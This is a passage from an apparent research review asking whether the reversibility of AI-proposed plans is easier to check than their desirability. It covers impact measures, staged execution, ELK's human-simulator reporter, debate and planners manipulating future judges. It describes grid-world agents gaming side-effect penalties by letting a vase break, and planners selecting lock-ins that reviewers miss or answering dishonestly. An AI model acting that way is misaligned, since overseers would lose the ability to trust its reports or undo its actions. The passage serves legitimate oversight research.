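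The new method also required less manual work because it found conditions that the description had left out, such as the fact that a stopped machine has no network address. The older tool wrongly reported some operations as irreversible until people added those conditions. The one operation without an exact undo, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks automatically, was rectifiable.

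These results are good, but they cover only the yes-or-no question of whether an action is reversible in all circumstances. Reviewers often want to know under which conditions an action is reversible, and that was much harder to determine. Daum and colleagues found partial undo plans in only a few domains, and most of those worked in half the cases. They consider better partial checks the most important remaining challenge.

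### From single actions to whole plans

Daum and colleagues prove that people can always return to the starting state if, and only if, every action is reversible in every state that can arise. When this condition holds, people can undo the steps in reverse order. If a set of actions meets the condition, one check of the set covers every plan that a planner could build from it, however long or ingenious. Testing actions one at a time can therefore cover the combinations that worried critics of reviewing ten thousand small changes.

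This result is the strongest formal point in favour of reversibility, because reviewers would no longer have to follow the plan. No similar result holds for desirability, since actions that are good on their own can do harm together.

The condition is demanding because it must hold "in every state that can arise". The town in the earlier example sells its boats, dismisses its lake warden and lets its right to drain the bays lapse. Today it could undo each of these changes, but perhaps it can recover the right to drain the bays only while it employs a warden. Letting the right lapse would then fail the test, because there is a state in which the loss is permanent, even though a check of today's circumstances alone would pass it.

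Few useful sets of real actions would fully meet the condition, but designers can restrict the exceptions. Daum and colleagues mention software from 1997 for controlling autonomous spacecraft, in which Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak's planner could use irreversible actions only to repair failures.

### Worst cases and correct models

A result such as PSPACE-completeness describes the hardest problems of each size, and many others may be easy. Undoing cloud operations is evidently one of the easier cases. Daum and colleagues attribute their success to typical actions affecting only a few facts, so that undoing them tends to be a small problem too. That is some reason for optimism about plans made of many modest, separate steps, but much less for a plan that reorganises an economy, where one step may change thousands of facts that other people's plans depend on.

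All of these results also assume that the model is correct. The missing conditions in the cloud example were a mild version of the problem, because a better method could infer them from what the model did contain. The problem is more serious when a fact is missing from the model altogether. If the town's model of the lake leaves out the weeds, the reviewer can simulate the undo plan, see the nets come up full and find every listed fact restored, even though the real nets would snag on the weeds.

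## Delayed effects, and whether acting in stages catches them

A town that doesn't trust its model of the lake can release a few fish, watch what they do and decide about the rest later. If the nets snag on weeds that nobody had thought of, the town finds out while there are still few fish to remove.

Some people think reversibility is easier to check than desirability only under staged execution, in which people carry out a plan in small steps and can observe the results and stop after each one. Reviewers then don't have to verify the whole plan in advance. They need to know only that the next step won't do permanent damage before they can react.

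In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler has agents act in stages while separate monitors watch. He argues that this makes failures less catastrophic even if the methods for making AI systems do what people intend are imperfect.

Acting in stages suits the projects he has in mind. A company can stop building a factory when the foundations crack, and a drug developer can test a drug on a few volunteers before treating thousands. In both cases the problem appears while people can still act on it. Staging helps much less when the problem appears after that point.

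### A check made too early

A check can miss a delayed effect even when the checker knows exactly how the world works. Turner and colleagues show this with an example involving their own impact measure, AUP, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

In the example, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. Its one auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns a point per step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes points count for less the later they come. Staying on forever is therefore worth

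1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

points, which is 25 when γ is 0.96.

An agent that disables the switch immediately can expect all 25 points. The basic version of AUP compares this with the agent's prospects after a single step of inaction. Turner and colleagues put those at γ/(1 − γ), or 24 points, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1 point. But an agent that kept doing nothing would shut down and earn no more points. Compared with that outcome, the penalty should be 1/(1 − γ), or 25. With γ at 0.996, the value in their experiments, it should be 250.

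The one-step comparison goes wrong because it counts an escape that the idle agent won't use. A reviewer could make the same mistake about the fish. The day after the release, the town could still net nearly all of them, so releasing them looks almost the same as leaving them in their tank. The reviewer will see the difference only by assuming, realistically, that nobody will net them that week.

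### Simulated futures

Turner and colleagues fix the measure by using a model to simulate two futures. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. A few steps later, the agent is on in the first future and off in the second, so the penalty is large.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. If the agent's effects are measured against a baseline that resets at every step, the agent is never penalized for the broken vase. The vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage.

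They also point out that the repair by Turner and colleagues compares the two futures at only one later moment, so it misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step *k*, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights add up to 1, so a permanent loss that begins after *d* steps receives γᵈ of the full penalty.

How much this matters depends on the length of a step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the minnows die out after five years. If a step is a month, the penalty for losing them shrinks to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of its full size. If a step is a day, it shrinks to about one hundred-millionth. The designer can correct this by raising γ to about 0.9997, but then the verdict depends on forecasts of events years ahead.

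Both groups tested their measures in small grid worlds several years ago. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an episode lasted at most 20 steps, and most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. Two of their five grids are relevant to delay. In one, the agent was supposed to leave its off-switch alone, even though the agent would then be shut down before reaching its goal. In the other, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was supposed to leave the vase safe afterwards.

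| Measure and what it compares the action with | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the vase safe |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, doing nothing from now on, with simulated futures | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, one idle step, without a model | No | Yes |
| AUP, never having acted | Yes | No |
| AUP, the starting state | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never having acted | No | No |

When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so letting it break removed the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same behaviour in five of the eight versions they tried with this baseline.

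The best version of AUP passed all five tests, but the tests involved a very short delay. The shutdown came within two steps, and the agents looked nine steps ahead with a model that was never wrong. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't run their own simulated futures on the off-switch grid because their method of computing them assumed that every action has one certain result.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested AUP in larger, randomly generated worlds that follow the rules of the Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die. The agents avoided many side effects, but this version of AUP again compared each action with a single idle step, so it did not solve the problem of delayed effects.

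For a real lake, simulated futures are only forecasts, and a model that leaves out weeds won't predict them. Acting in stages replaces some of the forecasting with observation, which can reveal what the model left out but takes time.

### How much time the town has

Staging catches a harmful effect if people notice it and finish responding before the way back closes. Let N be the time until somebody notices, R the time that the response takes, and W the time for which the way back stays open. The condition is

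N + R < W.

Suppose a yearly survey would show the minnows declining two years after the release. The council would then need a year to vote and hire a crew, and the crew would need another year to net the fish and drain the bays. With a reliable barrier at the outlet, the release becomes irreversible after six years, when weeds have spread too far for the nets to work. Without the barrier, it becomes irreversible after three years, when young fish reach the river.

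| | With a barrier | Without a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice (N) | 2 years | 2 years |
| Time to respond (R) | 2 years | 2 years |
| Time until the way back closes (W) | 6 years | 3 years |
| Result | Two years to spare | One year too late |

Without the barrier, the town would do everything on schedule and still fail. If it trapped fish every month and noticed the decline after six months, it would finish in two and a half years and succeed.

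The condition also narrows what the reviewer has to forecast. To rely on staging, the reviewer must know how long reversal will remain possible, but a safe lower limit is enough. It is much easier to establish that reversal will be possible for at least five years than to predict everything the fish will do in that time. This is the best argument for staging, since it replaces an open-ended forecast with a question about a few ways to reverse the plan and their deadlines.

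The argument is weaker for N, because people notice a change sooner when they are looking for it. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women, hoping to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it. A cautious doctor who started with ten patients and watched each of them closely until the birth would not have discovered this risk. N was about twenty years, and the effect on the daughters had become irreversible before they were born.

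The steps must also be far enough apart. If the town adds a batch of fish every month and the effect on the minnows takes two years to show, it will have added 24 more batches before anyone sees what the first one did. In effect, the town will have taken one large step without seeing any of the results. To learn from each batch before adding the next, it would have to wait two years between them, and ten batches would take about twenty years.

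### Warning signs in lakes

People can notice a problem sooner by looking for signs that come before the harm. A lake close to a sudden change tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements swing more widely and the swings last longer. Ecologists have tested whether such signs give enough warning to act.

Acting in stages caught a delayed effect in one experiment. University of Virginia's *Scientists develop early warning system toxic algae blooms* describes how a team under Michael Pace gradually fertilised a lake until its measurements crossed limits the team had set beforehand, then stopped adding nutrients. Algae growth soon fell, and the lake came to resemble an unfertilised one nearby. A third lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, which was enough time because the team could stop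 adding nutrients immediately.

In another experiment, closer to the town's plan, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to Peter Lake in Michigan. They saw statistical warnings more than a year before the food web finished changing. But in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method requires intense, continuous monitoring of the lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things, which may not be practical everywhere.

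Whether a warning comes in time also depends on how fast people can remove the cause. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) modelled a lake fishery that could collapse because of angling or because shoreline building destroyed habitat. People can reduce angling quickly, so in the model they could sometimes wait until the collapse had begun and still prevent it. Habitat grows back slowly, and Environmental Research Web (2009) reported that restoration would have to start at least 45 years before the collapse began to prevent it.

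Biggs and colleagues therefore advise against trial and error that waits for evidence of harm, which is what careless staging amounts to. They recommend setting critical levels for the indicators in advance, and say society must learn to respond faster to warnings. In the town's terms, R matters as much as N. Nobody can switch off a breeding fish population, so it is more like the shoreline than the anglers.

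The signs are not very reliable outside experiments. *Early warning signal have limited applicability to empirical lake data* tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world, and most of the indicators did no better than chance. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) offers a way to measure the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. If a monitor gives a false alarm after 1% of steps, a plan with 1,000 steps will stop needlessly about ten times, and people may start to ignore the alarm long before the tenth.

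### A thousand small risks

Suppose that each step of a plan carries an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible effect that nobody notices in time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such effect is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 100 steps, it is about 10%. To keep the chance over 1,000 steps down to 1%, the risk of each step would have to be about 0.001%.

Dividing a plan into steps doesn't create this risk. If the town replaces one step that carries a 1% risk with ten that carry 0.1% each, the total risk is still about 1%. It falls only if the town learns something between steps that makes it stop or change the plan. A plan to reorganise an economy would have thousands of steps however people arranged it, so reviewers would need a very low error rate on each.

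Assuming that the risks are independent could make the estimate too high or too low. If all 1,000 steps are safe as long as one barrier holds, they share a single risk, and the total could be little more than 0.1%. But if steps that are safe alone cause lasting damage together, the calculation could give a risk of zero for a plan that is certain to cause such damage.

Mistakes about desirability accumulate in the same way, but the town can correct them as it goes. Residents might dislike 50 of the 1,000 steps and reverse all 50. With staging, reviewers can misjudge desirability fairly often, as long as they almost never misjudge whether a step can be reversed.

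### Steps that close a door together

Each step in a cascade is reversible when people take it, but the steps together are not. For example, suppose a lake stays clear as long as no more than 100 kilograms of phosphorus, a nutrient in fertiliser, flow into it each year. Above that level it turns green, and it clears again only when the inflow falls to 40 kilograms. One farm opens beside the lake each year, and each farm adds 10 kilograms to the annual inflow.

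The lake stays clear as the first ten farms open, and the town could reverse any of these openings by closing the farm. The eleventh farm raises the inflow to 110 kilograms, and the lake turns green. Closing that farm brings the inflow back to 100 kilograms, but the lake stays green. To clear it, the town would have to close seven of the eleven farms.

Ecologists call this dependence on past states hysteresis. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* explains that feedbacks hold the new state in place, and that an ecosystem's benefits to people can remain fairly stable as pressure rises and then change suddenly. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* adds that such changes may be impossible to reverse on timescales that matter to managers. The town could therefore learn little about the eleventh stage from ten successful ones. Even if the town closed the tenth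 farm as a rehearsal and the lake stayed clear, the result would give it false confidence.

People's expectations can also produce cascades. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe what the technology scholar David Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast come true. Each decision to build is defensible, but together these decisions commit a country to one kind of energy system.

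Keeping a running total of the damage catches some cascades. Suppose the town rejects any step that lowers the chance of restoring the minnows by more than one percentage point, but compares the lake only with its state just before that step. Twenty approved steps could lower the chance by 20 points. Comparing the lake with its state before the plan began would reveal this loss. It wouldn't reveal the problem with the farms, because the lake remains fully recoverable until the eleventh farm opens. To catch that problem, the reviewer has to know roughly where the threshold is, and watching the lake while it's still clear doesn't show this.

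### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become costly and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his shorter version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

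Acting in stages doesn't automatically catch delayed effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies are still changing, and that many of their effects become evident only after people have deployed them widely and built them into economic and social life. A stage small enough to be safe may therefore be too small to show what the full plan would do.

The dilemma also makes the timing condition harder to meet, because R grows while people wait. Suppose that removing the fish would take two years today, but that each year of delay adds six months, as a fishing trade grows up and its owners organise against the netting. If the town notices the problem after two years, removal takes three more and finishes after five, within the six years that the barrier allows. If the town notices after three years, removal takes three and a half more, so it finishes a year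 and a half later and misses the deadline.

Collingridge thought people could keep some control by choosing technologies that make mistakes quick to discover and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect the rest of his work, which is largely about how to do this. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs where nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, and avoiding decisions that people can't take in stages. His warning signs, which he studied in cases such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle, were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

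Reviewers can look for these signs in a plan without forecasting its outcome or deciding whether they would like it. This supports the claim that reversibility is easier to check, at least for plans that become permanent because of the money and equipment they tie up. But a bucket of fertile fish passes all of Collingridge's tests, because it is cheap, small, quick to deliver and needs no infrastructure, and releasing the fish may be impossible to undo.

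He was also concerned about who monitors for harm. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, who dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s. The limit on safe exposure based on his findings turned out to be wrong. When one expert dominates a field, others may measure a harm for years without recognising it. Drexler's requirement for diverse and independent monitors would help, provided they don't all share the same mistaken idea of what is safe.

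### Buying time

The town can improve its chances of meeting the timing condition. More frequent surveys would shorten N but cost more. To shorten R, the council could keep a crew under contract and vote now for netting to begin automatically if the minnows fall below a set number. The town might then pay the crew for years without needing it, and a false alarm could lead the crew to destroy a healthy fish population.

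The town could also keep the release reversible for longer by using sterile fish. Lake managers already do this with grass carp, which eat water weeds, and several American states allow only sterile ones. Sterile fish can't establish a population in the river, so an escape ends when the escaped fish die, but the town has to buy new fish as the old ones die. Collingridge saw the same trade-off in industry, where small, flexible units are easier to change but lack the economies of scale of large ones.

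A trial in a fenced cove would reveal local effects before the fish reach the rest of the lake, but not effects that appear only at full scale. The trial would take time and money.

After each stage, residents can look at the lake and decide whether they like it, but they can't see whether they could still get the old lake back. In this respect, staging makes desirability easier to check than reversibility. To check reversibility, the town has to rehearse the undo plan by trying the nets. It could clear one bay every year and count the fish the crew missed. The town would then discover the weeds in time, but it would lose a bay's worth of fish each year, and success in one bay wouldn't prove that the crew could clear the whole lake.

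A slower pace helps with most of these problems, but it may have the most serious drawbacks of any remedy. If people spend one working day reviewing each of 1,000 steps, the review alone takes about four years, and the algae stay in the lake during that time. Collingridge counted competition among the obstacles to correcting a technology, and a town that waits two years between batches may finish after its neighbours.

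Drexler's readers raised the same concern about open agencies. One doubted that the arrangement could decide fast enough to stop a hostile AI system, and noted that there aren't enough people to oversee every machine in a project that uses vast numbers of tiny ones. Another replied that AI systems could do most of the evaluation, with 10 to 20 of them cross-checking each answer, which would take roughly 10 to 20 times as much computation. That would shorten both N and R considerably. But if the monitors work too fast for people to follow, residents will find out that the plan is becoming irreversible only if the monitors recognise and report it.

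## What happens when the planner searches for plans that pass

Weeds can ruin an undo plan by accident, but a planner can cause trouble more systematically. It may compare thousands of plans and propose the one that scores best among those the reviewer would approve. Plans selected this way aren't typical, so a check that seldom fails on typical plans may fail on them almost every time.

### One plan in ten thousand

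Suppose the planner has 10,000 candidate plans for clearing the lake, and 100 of them contain a hidden lock-in. The reviewer would catch 95 of these and miss 5. For simplicity, assume it would approve all the other 9,900. If the planner picked one of the 9,905 passing plans at random, it would pick a false pass about once in 2,000 tries, a risk many towns would accept.

But the planner ranks its plans by a score, such as how clear the water will be in twenty years for each dollar spent. If a hidden lock-in also raises this score, the five false passes move towards the top of the ranking. If it raises the score enough, the plan the town sees is almost certainly one of the five, even though the reviewer would still catch 95% of the lock-ins.

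How much a lock-in must add to a plan's score to put it first depends on how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of the 9,900 sound plans will typically score about 3.8 standard deviations above the average by chance. A lock-in would have to add about 2.7 standard deviations for one of the five to have an even chance of coming first. If it added four, one of the five would come first about 97% of the time. If it added only a little, it would rarely put any of them first.

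False passes can also be common when sound plans are rare, even if the planner doesn't use the score to choose among the plans that pass. Suppose the task is so hard that only 10 of the 10,000 candidates would succeed and leave a way back, while 100 would succeed by removing it. The reviewer rejects every plan that would fail, but again misses 5 of the 100 lock-ins. Fifteen plans pass, and a plan picked at random from them has a one-in-three chance of being a lock-in.

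### Whether either check leaves less to find

The arithmetic is the same for a desirability check. If 100 of the plans would do serious hidden harm and the reviewer misses five, a planner whose score rises with the harm will propose one of those five.

If the planner ranks plans by how good it expects reviewers to think they are, a plan moves up the ranking whenever reviewers overlook one of its harms, so the search directly favours their mistakes. A reversibility check has an advantage because the planner can rank plans by something else and use the check only as a pass mark. A plan then gains nothing by looking more reversible than it needs to.

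But lock-ins often raise the score anyway, because keeping a way back open costs money. A plan without sterile fish or a standby netting crew is cheaper. If the score depends on the water in twenty years, a plan also scores higher when no later council can remove the fish. Some hidden harms also raise the score because avoiding them costs money, but others don't affect it.

It is also hard to say which check leaves fewer false passes. A verdict of reversibility is false if the check overlooks even one permanent loss, so a plan can pass wrongly in many ways. And a single loophole can let through many plans, because the planner can vary every detail that doesn't affect the loophole. Ten such yes-or-no details give 1,024 plans that all pass wrongly.

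Reducing the number of false passes helps less than one might expect. If a stricter reviewer missed only one lock-in instead of five, and that lock-in added four standard deviations to its plan's score, the plan would still come first more than half the time. Reviewers would be much safer with no false passes, and here reversibility has an advantage. Daum and colleagues proved that a planner limited to actions that people can undo in every state that might arise can't build an irreversible plan, however long it searches. Any remaining false passes come from differences between the reviewers' model and the real lake, and a planner with a more accurate model of the lake may find them.

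### A door that the planner knows is closed

Reviewers could ask the planner whether its plan closes off any options. Christiano and colleagues consider asking an AI system a similar question in their example of a diamond in a vault. They first consider a more obvious remedy, installing more cameras that watch one another, but extra sensors may not be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also think it unnecessarily dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

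They would rather ask the system whether the camera shows what is really happening. If its predictive model can predict what a tampered camera will show, it must somehow represent the tampering. They add a second component to the model, a *reporter*, which answers questions using the model's internal representations. They train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the right answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

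Two different reporters would get every easy case right. The *direct translator* translates the model's inferences into human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the same video and actions. Their answers match whenever the person would be right, and differ when the plan is too sophisticated for the person to tell what happened.

For example, suppose a biologist has inspected the barrier at the lake's outlet and found nothing wrong, but the planner's model includes an old culvert that floods every few springs. The direct translator answers that the fish can leave the lake, while the human simulator answers that they can't. The town relies on the human simulator's answer and approves the release, although the planner's model predicts that the fish will escape.

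Training may favour the human simulator. If people ever give wrong answers during training, a reporter that copies their mistakes scores better than one that answers truthfully. The simulator may also be simpler to learn, because translating the planner's model of the world gets more complex as that model becomes more detailed, while a model of how people reason can stay much the same size.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In the paper, an answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. A system is *robustly capable* if it does as well as possible on its training objective, however its circumstances change. An evaluator rewards the answers it believes are true.

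Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake during training but would make one in some situation outside it, and the training method has no preference between robustly capable systems. Then training may produce a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, which is a general version of the human simulator. This can happen because honest answers and believable answers earn the same reward in every training situation. So no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the system can learn the pattern of them, every robustly capable system will be dishonest.

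Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions make the problem easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to fix this kind of training. But the main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems in other ways, such as by inspecting their internal workings.

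Planners could withhold what they know from either check, but honest reporting would help reversibility more. Whether the fish can leave the lake is a question of fact, like the questions in the theorem, whereas an honest answer about whether the lake will be better may still depend on values that the residents haven't settled. Reviewers can also learn the answers to some reversibility questions by trying the undo plan, and use them for training. They can't do this for a lock-in that takes thirty years to appear, so they would have to trust that honesty learned on short plans carries over to long ones.

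### Residents who come to like the fish

A planner could report every fact honestly and still change the people who will later decide whether to undo its plan. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second advertisement to that end. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Someone who examined how the viewer reached this conclusion would notice nothing wrong, and the outcome would count as good if judged by the viewer's later opinion.

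In the lake example, the plan might include a fishing festival and free rods for every schoolchild. Ten years later, the town still has the boats, the money and the legal right to drain the bays, but nobody wants to remove the fish. That could be a reasonable change of mind, since people learn to enjoy new things. It would be more worrying if the planner had chosen the festival from thousands of alternatives because it would make people unwilling to remove the fish. A reviewer who checked only whether the town could still remove them would approve the plan in either case.

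This weakness affects reversibility checks more than desirability checks. In a desirability check, today's residents judge the outcome by today's values. The planner might influence them through how it explains the plan, but not through the ten years that follow. A reversibility check leaves the judgement of value to later residents, who have lived with the plan for those ten years. Christiano and colleagues see a similar danger in their own proposal for letting future people judge, because it might be much easier for an AI system to make those people happy with the outcome than to preserve their options.

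They suggest detecting such manipulation without trying to understand it. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference between the many advertisements they might see. Nearly all possible future versions of the viewer would think a world of paperclips is rather bad, and only the one who saw the chosen advertisement would like it. If one version disagrees with almost all the others, and nothing the viewer cared about beforehand explains the difference, the AI system should discount that version's opinion.

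A reader objected that many AI systems might agree to promote the same mixture of aims. Most of the possible advertisements would then push the viewer in the same direction, and no version would stand out. Christiano agreed that the problem didn't require anything exotic. If two systems are trying to manipulate somebody, and each would succeed if the other failed, varying only one system's decisions doesn't reveal the manipulation. He hoped the comparison could vary all of their decisions at once, but wasn't sure this was realistic.

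The reader then asked why the method wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as those of a friend. Christiano replied that it would filter out anything that significantly changed people's values unless they specifically wanted to be influenced by it. People can decide in advance which arguments they want to hear. But if they can't define the difference between a helpful friend and a manipulative one, the method won't define it for them. They might then have to reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge one another, talk only to people they trusted, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers.

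Comparing possible versions of a person can also give the wrong answer when good judgement depends on unusual conditions. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, most atmospheres slowly impair people's judgement, so most versions of the person would be unsound. The AI system would need another rule, such as a presumption in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted.

They also suggest separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it, so that the planner gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. The town could approximate this by asking people from a similar lake elsewhere, who never had the festival, whether they would remove the fish. These outsiders might care about different things, a complication Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge. Voting now for automatic netting would also protect the decision from later changes of mind,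 including those that came from knowing the lake better.

### Systems that search for faults

Reviewers can have other AI systems look for faults in the planner's plans. If a second system independently caught 80% of the lock-ins that the reviewer missed, five false passes would fall to one on average, and a third such system would reduce the average to 0.2. But if all three learned from the same records of lakes, they might all miss the culvert, and the number would stay at five however many such systems checked the plans.

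Looking for faults works well for checking reversibility because a fault can be specific. A critic can point to the culvert, and the town can send somebody to look. One confirmed escape route for the fish is enough to reject the claim that the plan is reversible, at least if the town can't get them back from the river. Desirability is harder to check this way because a critic can find some harm in almost any plan, and reviewers still have to decide how much it matters.

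A critic may also persuade people of a fault that doesn't exist, or fail to mention one that does. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) addresses this with a collection of reasoning in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can test whether a critic finds genuine flaws or merely wins over the judge with bad arguments. The paper warns that the pressure to use bad arguments is likely to grow as questions get harder, because judges become less sure and rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting whoever sounds fluent. The collection can include only reasoning whose errors somebody has already found, so a good result on it is weaker evidence of how a critic handles faults that no human expert can find.

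### Debate, and flaws that nobody can locate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge, narrowing the dispute until it concerns something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system wrote the change and the other objects to it, and they narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

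Debate has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard pieces. Both debaters may know there is a mistake somewhere in the argument, but the honest one can't find it, so has nothing to show the judge. Researchers have found this problem in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate so that an unlocated flaw counts against the system making the argument. That system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second system, the estimator, only has to estimate how probable each one is. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without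 needing much more computing power.

But some correct arguments lose as well. The prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. The first debater breaks the claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The second either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the smaller claims, or picks one of them to dispute further. The guarantees are stronger than before because they hold for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other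 does.

Their main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the first debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. That is a quarter of the list, so the second debater has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie by checking one listed paper at random. If the first debater instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one would overturn the claim, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it.

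This counts against a strict reversibility check. "Everything on the town's list can be restored" is false if even one item can't be, so it resembles the claim about 50 papers. If just one of 200 items can't be restored, a random pick has a one in 200 chance of finding it. The chance of finding the false claim falls further if each item depends on 200 further conditions, and so on. In general, if the chance of picking a false claim is one in ρ at each of *d* levels, the debaters need on the order of ρᵈ attempts. Over three levels, that is 64 if ρ is 4 and eight million if ρ is 200. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but can't analyse.

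A more lenient check is much easier to debate. Suppose the town would accept a plan if at least 180 of the 200 items were restorable, and the planner claims that all of them are. If the plan doesn't qualify, at least 21 of those claims are false, and a random pick finds one more than 10% of the time. The town would have to keep a separate, short list of anything it couldn't bear to lose. It can also ask for more than one way to undo a change. If the planner offers three methods of removing the fish and any one would be enough, the claim that the fish can be removed is false only if all three fail, so testing the easiest one to test would expose a false claim.

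Many judgements of desirability rest on a large number of modest considerations, and an error in one rarely changes the verdict. Debate should therefore help more with these judgements than with a strict judgement of reversibility. The exception is a plan with one overlooked catastrophe, which is equally hard to find in either case unless a critic already knows where to look. Reversibility is easier to judge at the end of the debate, when the judge must settle a question such as whether a culvert floods. People are more likely to get that right than to agree on what a summer's swimming is worth, and the theorems assume that the judge's answers are correct.

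### Tests by somebody else, and planners with no stake

Somebody other than the planner can test the undo plan. Testing helps most with checking reversibility, because the crew either clears the fish from a bay or doesn't. The town can test the release too, but residents would still have to decide whether they liked the result. If the town picks the bay and the date after the planner has committed to a plan, the planner can't choose one to suit that test.

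The advantage shrinks if the planner can revise and resubmit. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of bad undo plans. If the planner submits 50 bad plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Resubmitting lets the search find plans that pass the test as well as the review. A town can limit this by allowing few resubmissions or by holding some tests back until the end.

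People can also try to use a planner that has no stake in whether the town adopts its plan. In Drexler's open agency, for example, models propose plans on request and don't carry them out. Such a planner has no reason to hide an irreversible step. This removes deliberate deception from the checks for both reversibility and desirability. It may help the reversibility check somewhat more, because a planner with its own aims would have a particular reason to stop people from undoing its work.

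But the selection argument applies even if the planner doesn't want anything. A program that only sorts 10,000 plans by score will put the same five false passes at the top. A system without aims isn't guaranteed to answer honestly, either. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed as a safer alternative.

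A more direct remedy is to search less hard. *Soft optimization* means choosing a plan without maximizing its score, for example by picking at random from the plans that score well. A participant in the discussion of *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argues that this addresses the root of the problem, whereas impact measures address only "a (particularly bad) symptom". The participant expects to need soft optimization mainly for the first very capable systems, which could then help people find a more permanent solution.

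If the lake planner chose at random from the top 1% of passing plans, it would choose from 99 plans, which would probably include all five false passes. The risk of picking a false pass would be about 5%, far better than near certainty but still about a hundred times the risk of a random draw from all the passing plans. Choosing from the top 10% would reduce the risk to about 0.5%, but the town would usually get a worse plan for clearing its lake. Soft optimization helps both checks equally, because it weakens the search without making either question easier to answer.

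## What reversibility checks on software agents have shown

AI agents already edit files, change databases and book flights, and several research teams have built ways to tell which of these actions people can undo. This is much easier than checking a superhuman plan would be. Each agent has a limited set of documented tools, most effects appear immediately, and researchers can reset a test environment and try again. No planner in these studies searched for actions that would evade the check.

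### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into their five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 tools R0 and 115 R4, but only 31 R1, which requires exact restoration.

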